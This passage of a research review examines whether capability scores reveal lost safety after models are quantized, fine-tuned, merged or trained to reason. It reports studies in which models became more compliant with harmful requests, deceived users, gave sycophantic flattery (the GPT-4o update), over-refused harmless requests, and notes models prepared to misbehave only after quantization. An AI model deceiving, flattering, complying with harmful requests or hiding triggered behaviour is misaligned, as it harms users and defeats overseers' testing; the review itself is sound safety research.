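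That check left other copies of the same model in the data, and the features and the cut-off came from the full set, so the index might do worse on a new model. Catching ten out of ten is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72 percent. Kadadekar says that developers must recalibrate the index before using it elsewhere and that a low-risk result does not certify a copy as safe. The index is also not a capability metric, because it requires the model's replies to harmful requests.

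Other attempts have had weaker results. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) studied how well safety training survives later fine-tuning, and found that a metric based on perplexity had a correlation of 0.28 with the safety that remained (an R-squared of about 0.08). The study recommends the metric for quick comparisons of training strategies, but not in place of a safety test. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) looks for altered safety training in a model's internal activity. When the researchers left out one of their 14 models at a time and set the thresholds using the other 13, the method was right 71 percent of the time.

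A strong correlation alone would not be enough to validate a metric. Across the nine 2-bit copies in *Saying, Not Knowing*, the rise in perplexity and the loss of word definitions had a rank correlation of 0.96, yet the researchers could not tell from any perplexity limit how much a particular copy had lost. Counting changed answers is not enough either. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) compares 715 pairs of original and updated models and finds that the share of changed answers does not rank the updates by harm.

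For some classes, a developer may not need a metric. If refusal barely changed in any GGUF copy with at least four bits per weight, as the judge model's labels suggest for Kadadekar's 22 copies, the developer could rely on the format alone. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one copy in 20 exceeds the margin, the developer would need to test 59 independent copies and find none that exceeds it.

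## Why studies of compressed models disagree about refusal

A developer can approve copies by format alone only if the format affects refusal in much the same way every time. Some studies of 4-bit storage have found that it weakens refusal, others that it changes little, and a few that it makes certain models refuse more. The results differ partly because the studies use different tests and partly because the copies themselves differ. Kaya found that two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently even when they use the same number of bits per weight.

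### The conflicting results

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) made an early broad comparison in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. They compressed three models with 13 billion weights (Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna), using two quantization methods and three pruning methods, and scored the copies on eight aspects of trustworthiness, such as toxicity, privacy and fairness. The 8-bit copies scored almost the same as the originals, and the 4-bit copies also lost little. Pruning half of the weights did much more damage. Storing the weights at 3 bits lowered several trustworthiness scores without a similar loss on a general knowledge test. The models are now old, and we can learn little from the study about refusal in the usual sense, because it counted any reply outside the expected answers (such as "agree" or "disagree") as a refusal, including confused replies.

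Later studies looked at safety more directly and reached different conclusions. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every quantization method it tested made models less safe. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used six methods to make 66 quantized copies of four models, then tested the copies on four safety benchmarks. Methods that round a finished model could weaken safety, and so could methods that train a model to tolerate rounding. No method was consistently the safest across models, benchmarks and bit widths.

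Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, were more optimistic. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits using GPTQ, and at 4 bits using AWQ. Six judge models labeled about 322,000 replies. For seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often against the 4-bit copy than against the original. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest of the nine before compression, where the success rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. The overall result is hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's audit, in which most AWQ copies lost many refusals.

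In Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, even the copies of one model disagree. They gave 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks to Qwen3-4B, to an 8-bit copy and to two 4-bit copies:

| What the rate measures (percent) | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit, AWQ | 4-bit, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions | 83.3 | 80.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 |
| Handling everyday requests | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 57.7 |
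| Complying with harmful requests | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| Complying with requests to deceive | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |

A developer who chose between the 4-bit copies by how well they follow instructions would pick INT4, which complied more often with both harmful and deceptive requests. If the runs are treated as independent samples, chance could explain INT4's rise of 4.3 points on harmful requests, because the 95 percent interval extends about 6 points either way. The rise of 11 points in deception is too large for chance to explain.

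When the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was compressed to INT4, its measured compliance with harmful requests rose from 56.7 to 77.6 percent. But a quality gate would have rejected this copy, because 42 percent of its replies to those requests had become repetitive loops and its score on a coding test had fallen from 41.5 to 9.2 percent.

Software can also quantize a model's cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens the model has already processed. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Mistral 7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. The precision at which refusals began to collapse differed by as much as four bits between model families, and no bit width was safe for all of them. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, also by Xu, Kumarappan and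 Zhou, attributes these differences to whether the internal signals that carry refusal coincide with the extreme values that a quantizer has to accommodate.

### Two shifts of opposite sign

Kaya's experiments offer the best explanation so far of why results for stored weights vary. They cover the chat models Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit format is the default in mlx-lm, a program that runs models on Apple computers. The format divides the weights into groups of 64 and rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values available to its group. Kaya set the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data they applied to.

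Kaya compared each copy with its original in two settings. In the first, the test described earlier, each of 562 harmful requests came with the start of a compliant reply. In the second, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote their replies from the beginning, as happens in most real misuse. A judge model then decided whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

| Change in compliance of the 4-bit copy (points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B |
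|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already begun | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Model opens the reply | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Two of these changes were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and they went in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent when the reply had already begun, while Llama 3.2 3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0 to 34.8 percent.

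Because both versions answered the same prompts, the statistical test uses only the prompts on which they differed. Llama and its quantized copy differed on 67 jailbreak prompts: only the original complied with 54, and only the copy complied with the other 13. If quantization were equally likely to change a response toward compliance or refusal, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a million. Qwen2.5-3B shifted in the opposite direction, with only the copy complying on 68 prompts and only the original on 33.

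Kaya's 8-bit controls moved by at most 1.2 points when the reply had already begun, and Llama's fell by 1.3 points in the jailbreak test. All four confidence intervals include zero, so the two 4-bit shifts are not a general effect of altering the weights slightly.

Averaging across models would have hidden the Qwen2.5-3B result. When Kaya pooled the three models in the first setting, there were 138 cases where only the 4-bit copy complied and 112 where only the original did, a difference that chance could easily produce.

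### How the test changes the answer

The same 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B looks less safe in one of Kaya's settings and unchanged in the other. Two studies could therefore test the same copy and disagree only because they used different prompts.

A study of 16 language models by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) helps to explain why prompts matter so much. As Kaya summarises it, quantization shrinks the margins of a model's decisions rather than merely adding random noise, and it affects some kinds of decision more than others. A margin is the gap in log-probability between the option a model prefers and the next best one. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives the proposed relationship as

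margin after ≈ c × margin before + b

where c is usually below 1. With invented values of 0.9 for c and −0.2 for b, a copy would change its choice wherever the original's margin was below about 0.22, and nowhere else. A blunt harmful request that the original refuses by a wide margin would be unaffected, while a jailbreak prompt that nearly fools it could go the other way.

*Sirius-Tiamat* tested the idea on a small model that chooses from fixed options. The damage looked more like a downward shift with growing noise than like shrinkage, but the decisions that changed were still mostly those with small margins. Only 4 percent of the test items similar to the model's training tasks had a margin below 1, compared with 59 percent of items from public datasets. This explained much of why the same compression changed more decisions on the public datasets. A refusal test of easy requests could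 likewise miss damage that a harder test would find.

The results also depend on how often the original model complies. If it complies with 1 percent of requests, a compressed copy has almost no room to comply less, so most changes will make the copy look worse. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45 percent of the jailbreak prompts, so a compressed copy's rate could rise or fall substantially.

Some studies count the refusals a model loses under compression but not those it gains. The main safety measure in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) is the share of prompts refused by the original model that the compressed version complies with. In Kaya's results, Llama's original did not comply with 220 of the 400 jailbreak prompts, and its 4-bit copy complied with 13 of those. This measure would show a loss of about 6 percent, even though the copy complied with 41 fewer prompts overall.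 Mistral 7B's loss of 15.2 percent under cache quantization therefore does not necessarily mean that its overall refusal rate fell.

Sampling settings add further variation. Prasad and Pal found that raising the temperature, which adds randomness to a model's choice of tokens, made the decisions of vulnerable models much less stable, even when their average attack success changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature did not consistently worsen each other's effects. In some tests, *Q-resafe* generated 49 replies to each request, with different sampling settings. A model that complies 2 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of complying at least once in 49 independent attempts, so a tester who counts any success will report a far higher rate than one who takes a single reply.

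Small tests can also exaggerate the effect of compression. On a preliminary set of 200 jailbreak prompts, Qwen3-4B's 4-bit copy complied 10 percentage points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the increase was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction. A study that used only the first set would have reported a substantial loss of safety.

### Imitating the rounding error

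Differences in testing don't explain why Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B moved in opposite directions. Any disturbance of its weights may push a given model in the same direction, with that direction varying between models. Or the direction may depend on exactly how the software rounded each weight.

To find out which, Kaya subtracted the original weights from the rounded ones to get the rounding error for each table of weights. Kaya then built 16-bit models with imitation errors of the same size and tested each model in the setting where its 4-bit copy had shifted.

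| Version | What it shares with the real rounding error | Qwen2.5-3B (points) | Llama 3.2 3B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | Everything | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| W + E, kept in 16 bits | Everything except the storage format | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Three shuffled errors | The same values within each group of 64 weights, in a different order | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three Gaussian errors | Only the overall size in each row of weights | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
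| Mirrored error, W − E | The size and place of every error, with the sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The 16-bit version with the real error reproduced both shifts, which rules out the software's special arithmetic for 4-bit weights as the cause. If any disturbance of that size were enough to cause the shifts, the random Gaussian errors should have moved each model the same way as its 4-bit copy, but their effects were mixed. The shuffled errors test whether the error values matter regardless of which weights receive them. For Qwen2.5-3B, they too had no consistent effect. Averaged over all six random versions, the change was +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama 3.2 3B, and both intervals include zero.

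The mirrored error is a sharper test of whether a model tends to shift in one direction when disturbed. A model that always becomes more compliant when disturbed would do so under both the real error, E, and the mirrored error, −E. In both models, the estimate changed sign instead. Neither mirrored result was significant alone, but each differed clearly from the result for the real error.

The two results also allow a simple division of the shift. Half the difference between them is the part that reverses with the error, and half their sum is the part that does not. For Llama 3.2 3B:

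(−10.3 − 3.7) / 2 = −7.0

(−10.3 + 3.7) / 2 = −3.3

About two-thirds of Llama's shift depended on the sign of the error, and up to a third may be a general lean towards non-compliance. The shuffled errors are also some evidence of a general lean, since on average they produced nearly half of the real shift. The case against a general lean is therefore stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama.

One random Gaussian error made Llama 6.5 points more compliant, and one randomly shuffled error made it 7.3 points less compliant, although both were exactly as large as the real rounding error. Refusal can apparently shift by several points in either direction depending on the random details of the error. Six random versions per model are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the results make it less surprising that studies of different copies disagree.

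### Half the rounding error

Kaya also scaled the real error up and down. The capability measure is again the likelihood of the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. Capability loss is the rise in average negative log-likelihood per token, measured in nats.

| Size of the error | Llama: loss (nats per token) | Llama: change in compliance (points) | Qwen2.5-3B: loss (nats per token) | Qwen2.5-3B: change in compliance (points) |
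|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.005 | −5.8 | 0.033 | +2.7 |
| Real | 0.038 | −10.3 | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| Double | 0.224 | −17.8 | 0.855 | +10.7 |

At half the real compression error, Llama's log-likelihood fell by 0.005 nats per token. This raises perplexity by 0.5 percent, a change small enough to pass any ordinary capability check. But the model also complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, a drop equal to 5.8 percent of all the prompts (95 percent interval 2.2 to 9.2). This drop was more than half of the one at full error, although the likelihood loss was only about an eighth as large.

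The reason may be mathematical. An original model assigns high probability to its own replies, so disturbing its weights in either direction tends to reduce that probability. In Llama, both the real error and its mirror image increased the loss, by 0.038 and 0.061 nats. The original therefore sits near the bottom of a valley, where a small step makes little difference. Compliance behaves more like a steady slope, up in one direction and down in the other. If a is the size of the error, then roughly:

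likelihood loss ≈ k × a²

change in compliance ≈ s × a

where k and s are constants for the model and the error pattern. Halving the error then cuts the loss to a quarter but the change in compliance only to half. Kaya's figures don't follow these formulas exactly, but in both models the loss grew much faster than the change in compliance. Pinsker's inequality has the same form, because its limit on the change in refusal shrinks only with the square root of the divergence. As quantization methods improve, likelihood may therefore become a less useful warning about refusal, since the remaining loss can be too small to notice while the change in refusal is not.

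This version was not a case of hidden danger, because no one releases copies with half the usual rounding error and the change that did not show up in likelihood was a fall in compliance. But a developer who saw only the small likelihood loss of 0.005 could not have known whether compliance had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

### A copy that complied less but was not safer

Llama's 4-bit copy complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original, but it also refused more harmless requests, which a safer copy would not do. Kaya tested both models on 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The original refused 9.5 percent of them, fully or in part, and the copy refused 15.2 percent, a rise of 5.7 points with an interval from 1.4 to 10.0.

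Non-compliance with the harmful jailbreak prompts rose from 55.0 to 65.2 percent. The odds of non-compliance rose by a factof about 1.5, compared with about 1.7 for the odds of refusing the harmless requests. The copy complied less often with prompts that looked like jailbreaks, whether or not the request was harmful. Refusals of 250 plainly worded safe requests barely changed, falling by 0.4 points.

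The check on jailbreak-style requests was exploratory, and correcting for Kaya's other comparisons would weaken its result. It still shows why a test of over-refusal should include some harmless prompts written in the same style as the harmful ones. Qwen3-4B changed in the opposite direction, with its 4-bit copy's refusal rate on harmless jailbreak-style requests 8.6 points lower.

### Whether "4-bit quantization" is a class

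Kaya compared 4-bit formats, and the results make it doubtful that the next 4-bit copy of a model will behave like past ones, even copies of the same model. Each figure is the change in compliance in the setting where that model's default 4-bit copy had shifted.

| 4-bit format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B (points) | Llama 3.2 3B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mlx-lm default | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
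| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | Unusable copy | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| llama.cpp's Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The default format and AWQ use the same number of bits and had similar effects on Qwen2.5-3B, but only the default changed Llama. Q4_K_M changed neither model significantly. Its extra half bit doesn't explain the result on Qwen2.5-3B, because an mlx-lm copy with 5.00 bits per weight still complied 4.1 points more often than the original.

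Likelihood would not have helped the developer choose. The MXFP4 copies of Llama and Qwen2.5-3B both lost more likelihood than their default copies did, but complied less often. Likelihood did expose the unusable GPTQ copy, whose perplexity was about 11,000 times the original's. A task benchmark might have ranked the formats better, but Kaya didn't run one.

The same compression method can have different effects on refusal in different studies. Refusal fell by about 23 points in Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B but showed no clear change in Kaya's. The two studies used different prompts, measures and software, so we can't tell which of these was responsible. AWQ and GPTQ also use sample text to decide how to round the model's weights, so copies made with different text will have different rounding errors. SparseGPT, a pruning method, was also sensitive to its sample text, so Hong and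 colleagues averaged its results over three random samples.

A developer who pools all 4-bit copies will probably find a relationship between capability and refusal with too much scatter to be useful. Some copies would refuse more and others less, so the average change in refusal could be close to zero even if individual copies moved by 10 points. Under Schultzberg's rule, nearly every new copy would then need a direct test. Attackers can also prepare models that behave well until someone quantizes them, and a record of ordinary copies would not reveal this.

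Q4_K_M is a more promising class. None of Kadadekar's six copies in that format was a hidden-danger case, and neither of Kaya's two showed a significant shift. But the two studies overlap in their models, and Kadadekar rejected one of the six copies on other grounds. The interval for Kaya's Llama copy extends to a 6-point rise in compliance, so that copy would not meet a 5-point margin.

Storage at 8 bits has the best record. Hong and colleagues found almost no change in trustworthiness, and no 8-bit copy in Kaya's study shifted significantly after correction. The closest to significance was an 8-bit llama.cpp copy of Llama 3.2 3B, which complied 2.8 points less often than its original. Agnihotri and colleagues' 8-bit copy of Qwen3-4B complied with slightly fewer harmful requests and somewhat more requests to deceive, but both differences could be due to chance. Kaya recommends 8 bits where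 memory allows, though an 8-bit copy takes up nearly twice as much space as a 4-bit one. Because these studies cover few models and measure safety in different ways, they don't together provide the 59 independent copies needed to show that fewer than one in 20 shifts by more than a given margin.

A developer can keep narrowing the class of compressed models for which a metric is validated, to one format, one software version and one original model. With simple rounding, the class can shrink to a single file, because everyone who converts the same weights with the same settings gets the same copy. Validating the metric would then require testing refusal directly on that file, which would make the metric unnecessary. But the result would apply to everyone who downloads the file, so its publisher could run the test once for all of them.

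## What further training does to refusal when benchmark scores hold

Rounding a model's weights changes its refusals by accident. Developers who fine-tune a model, merge it with another or train it to reason are trying to change its behaviour in particular ways, and they expect some scores to rise. A quality gate checks for lost capability, so it is unlikely to stop a copy that has become better at its task and also more willing to help with harmful requests.

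### Training on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that ordinary training data can weaken refusal. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, both now long outdated, on public datasets of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the model had fully complied.

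After one pass through Alpaca, one of these collections, the share of instructions on which GPT-3.5 Turbo got a 5 rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. Llama-2's share rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. Dolly, a similar collection, had a slightly smaller effect on both models.

However, capability fell in this experiment. On MT-Bench, where a judge model rates general ability from 1 to 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 8.00 to 6.68 after the Alpaca training, about the level of the much weaker Llama-2-13b-chat. A check based on MT-Bench would have stopped this copy. Another copy, whose safeguards the researchers deliberately removed, scored higher, at 7.46, although its rate of fully harmful replies was 91.8 percent.

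Qi and colleagues point out that people usually fine-tune a model for one task and may accept a lower general score. For these users, the gate would be the task score. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) measured task scores and safety after training Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four tasks. They scored reasoning and programming with standard tests, and the other two tasks with BERTScore. Compliance is the share of Qi and colleagues' 330 instructions that drew a harmful reply.

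| Training data | Task score before | Task score after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.22% | 14.80% |
| Conversations between patients and doctors | 0.52 | 0.57 | 1.22% | 38.85% |
| Programming | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1.22% | 11.67% |
| Use of software tools | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.22% | 3.45% |

Every task score rose, so all four copies would have passed a gate based on these scores. Three of them would be hidden-danger cases if a rise in compliance counts as an equal fall in refusal. The size of the improvement did not show which copy's refusal had fallen most, since the reasoning data raised the task score most and the medical data reduced refusal most.

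The same medical training had a much milder effect on two other models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's task score rose from 0.53 to 0.57, and its compliance rose from 5.85 to 9.79 percent. Gemma-2B's task score rose from 0.52 to 0.55, and its compliance rose from 3.04 to 7.03 percent. Farn and colleagues did not run a general benchmark on any of these copies. Some may have lost general ability, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, in which case a broader gate could have caught them.

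### Which data weaken refusal

The largest recent comparison of training data is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). It covers 138 fine-tuned copies of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, trained on five harmless datasets. In 84 copies, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The study has no capability scores, so it shows how refusal depends on the data but not whether a gate based on such scores would have detected the change.

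Most of the copies used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each dataset had 21 LoRA copies, made from seven of the models. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21, Dolly in 18 and a programming version of Alpaca in 15. The median rises in compliance were 22, 22 and 15 points. These three datasets teach a model to follow many kinds of instruction. The other two, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exam questions), each teach one narrow task and mostly left refusal unchanged. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 points.

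The subject of the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether refusal will weaken. Farn and colleagues' medical conversations greatly weakened refusal in one model, while Cao and colleagues' medical exam questions did not weaken it in any. This may be because training on conversations, like training on Alpaca, rewards the model for fully answering whatever a user asks, whereas an exam question calls for one correct option. The two studies used different models and training settings, so this remains a guess.

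GSM8K can't simply be listed as a safe dataset, because even the same model can give conflicting results after training on it. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept its refusals after training on GSM8K. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in that model after LoRA training on the same dataset. It also proposes a constrained form of training that preserved much more of the safety, with competitive mathematics scores.

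### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects the training data doesn't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning only on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it with bad advice in other fields and with some data that looks harmless.

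A model that has become worse at everything will also give more bad answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to separate the two problems. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test prompts on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

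shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived users in 20 percent of replies before training and 60 percent after, the shift would be 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. A shift of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. Capability is the average score on three tests, which cover science questions, school mathematics and instruction following. Coherence is the share of replies that make sense and respond to the prompt. Each row averages a model's results over the 13 datasets.

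| Model | Average shift in bad behaviour | Capability (points) | Refusal (points) | Coherence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −6.3 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −4.1 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −2.8 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | +2.5 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | +3.8 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −1.6 | −12.9 |
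| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models stayed within 2 points of their original capability on average, but four of those six still had shifts of about 0.2 or more. Capability loss may give some warning of a shift, though most of the evidence for this comes from one model. The correlation between the change in capability and the shift is −0.66 across all eight models, but −0.24 without Ministral-3-14B, which did worst on both measures.

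Refusal rates would not have given much warning either. After training, Gemma-3-12B scored slightly higher on capability and refused slightly more often, but it behaved worse on all eight measures, so a developer who tested only refusal would have missed the decline.

Coherence would have been more useful, since it fell by 11 to 27 points in six models, enough for a check of text quality to flag many of these copies. The worrying exception is Gemma-4-31B, whose capability, refusal and coherence all changed by less than 1 point but whose shift in deception was 0.425. The original models already deceived in 46 to 70 percent of replies to these prompts, so a shift of that size means a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

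Most of the change came from the content of the training answers rather than from the training itself. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones, using the same settings and random seed. The average shift in these controls was close to zero.

Qwen3.8-27B's shift may have been near zero because its design differs from that of the other models and LoRA did not reach the parts of most layers that combine information across tokens. The result doesn't show that the model would stay well behaved under a different kind of fine-tuning.

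*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, and a correlation of 0.67 between model size and severity. Domingues and colleagues found shifts in most of their models, which had 4 to 70 billion weights, but no clear relationship with size. The two studies covered different model sizes and used different tests, and EMERGE may detect changes that a single overall rate misses. In EMERGE's comparison, copies trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions that most earlier studies used, although their discrimination had shifted by 0.18.

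*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also reports that models learned the task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90 percent of the task performance. Lowering the learning rate removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance. A well-behaved copy of a model and a misaligned one therefore have nearly the same task score.

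### Merging models

Farn and colleagues looked for a way to recover lost refusals without any extra safety data. They merged each fine-tuned copy with the chat model it came from. In the simplest method, every weight becomes a weighted average:

merged weight = (1 − λ) × original weight + λ × fine-tuned weight

λ = 0 gives the original model, and λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned copy. The medical task results are the clearest evidence in this literature that a task score can fail to reflect a large difference in safety.

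| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Medical task score | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 1.22% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.57 | 38.85% |
| Merged by simple averaging | 0.57 | 4.06% |
| Merged with SLERP | 0.58 | 24.27% |
| Merged with DARE | 0.58 | 23.41% |

SLERP and DARE are other common merging methods. The last four versions differ by at most 0.01 in task score, but their compliance ranges from 4 to 39 percent. Farn and colleagues chose λ for each merging method by task score alone, so a developer doing the same with SLERP would have got six times as many harmful replies as with simple averaging, and a slightly better task score. On the other three tasks, every copy merged by simple averaging matched or beat the fine-tuned one, with compliance between 2.4 and 6.4 percent.

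*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports similar results for medical and financial versions of Llama 3, with large gains in safety and little or no loss on specialist benchmarks.

Merging helps in these cases because one of the two models refuses reliably. Earlier, Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result less safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base versions, which had not been trained as chat models. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, worsened as the share of base weights grew, and levelled off at around 43 to 60 percent. Scores on WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge, barely moved, with Qwen's staying between 60 and 62 percent, so monitoring WMDP alone would have missed the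 decline in safety.

Merging can also preserve refusal while destroying a related ability. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the small model Gemma-3-1B to refuse jailbreak prompts and another to grade how harmful a medical request is on a four-level scale, then merged the two copies using each of four methods. The merged models refused 81 to 85 percent of the jailbreak prompts, close to the 88 percent refused by the copy trained to refuse. But they graded at most 12.9 percent of requests correctly, compared with 77 percent for the copy trained to grade and 25 percent for random guessing.

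The refusal copy was trained on about 29 times as many examples as the other copy, and its weights had moved four to five times as far from the original. When Choudhary and colleagues cut its training data to match the other copy's, the balance between the two abilities shifted the other way under one merging method, with refusal at 29.2 percent and grading accuracy at 20.0 percent. That balance can therefore depend on how much training each parent had, which a benchmark score for either parent would not reveal. The study did not measure general capability.

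### Training models to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often train them on worked solutions to hard problems. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that this training raised the reasoning accuracy of one model, s1.1-32B, but also raised its score for harmful replies from 16.70 to 60.40. A check based only on reasoning benchmarks would have shown an improvement and missed the increase in harmful replies.

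The researchers then gave the model safety training, which made it less harmful but worse at reasoning. Accuracy fell by 7.09 percent with one safety dataset and by 30.91 percent with another, a loss they called the safety tax. In both stages, capability and safety moved in opposite directions.

Later work found that developers can avoid most of the loss in reasoning accuracy from safety training. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), about 1,000 safety examples cut compliance with harmful requests to between 4.0 and 7.3 percent, and reasoning accuracy stayed close to the original's. That mixture included 100 harmless examples. Without them, compliance fell further, to 2.0 percent or less, but over-refusal reached as much as 54.7 percent. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that models trained only on general reasoning data did well on general tasks but very poorly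 on safety, and that adding safety examples greatly improved safety while preserving the general scores.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a large company concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

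Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they worried more about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the user results over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

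The A/B test had a weakness that offline benchmarks don't share. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward signals, and it also looked at ratings of this kind among its A/B test results. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its replies have become better for the user. Schultzberg's method treats the A/B test as the true endpoint, but here it was only another surrogate, this time for users' wellbeing.

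OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Its account includes no scores, so we can't tell how much the model's behaviour changed or whether any existing metric had fallen.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over problems such as deception, hallucination and personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users opt in to testing certain models before release.

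### How training differs from compression

For small changes to a model's weights, a simple approximation shows why capability and refusal can move together in one case and apart in another:

change in capability ≈ c · Δw

change in refusal ≈ r · Δw

Δw lists the change in every weight, and c and r list how strongly capability and refusal respond to each one. The dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding the results. Quantization rounds the weights without regard to r, so refusal can rise or fall, as it did in Kaya's copies. Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the training answers more likely, so the task score usually rises. The effect on refusal depends on what else those answers teach the model. If the developer adds examples of refusing harmful requests, both the task score and refusal can rise.

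Across past fine-tunes, the relationship between capability and refusal would thus depend on the training data. Higher capability might go with less refusal among copies trained only on reasoning problems, while copies trained on a mixture with safety examples might refuse more with no change in capability. To validate a capability metric for fine-tuning, a developer would have to define the class of fine-tunes by training data as well as by model and method.

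Narrow exam questions are the most promising class of training data so far. None of the 24 model copies that Cao and colleagues trained on MedQA showed weakened refusal. But the copies came from only eight models, and zero failures in eight is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31 percent.

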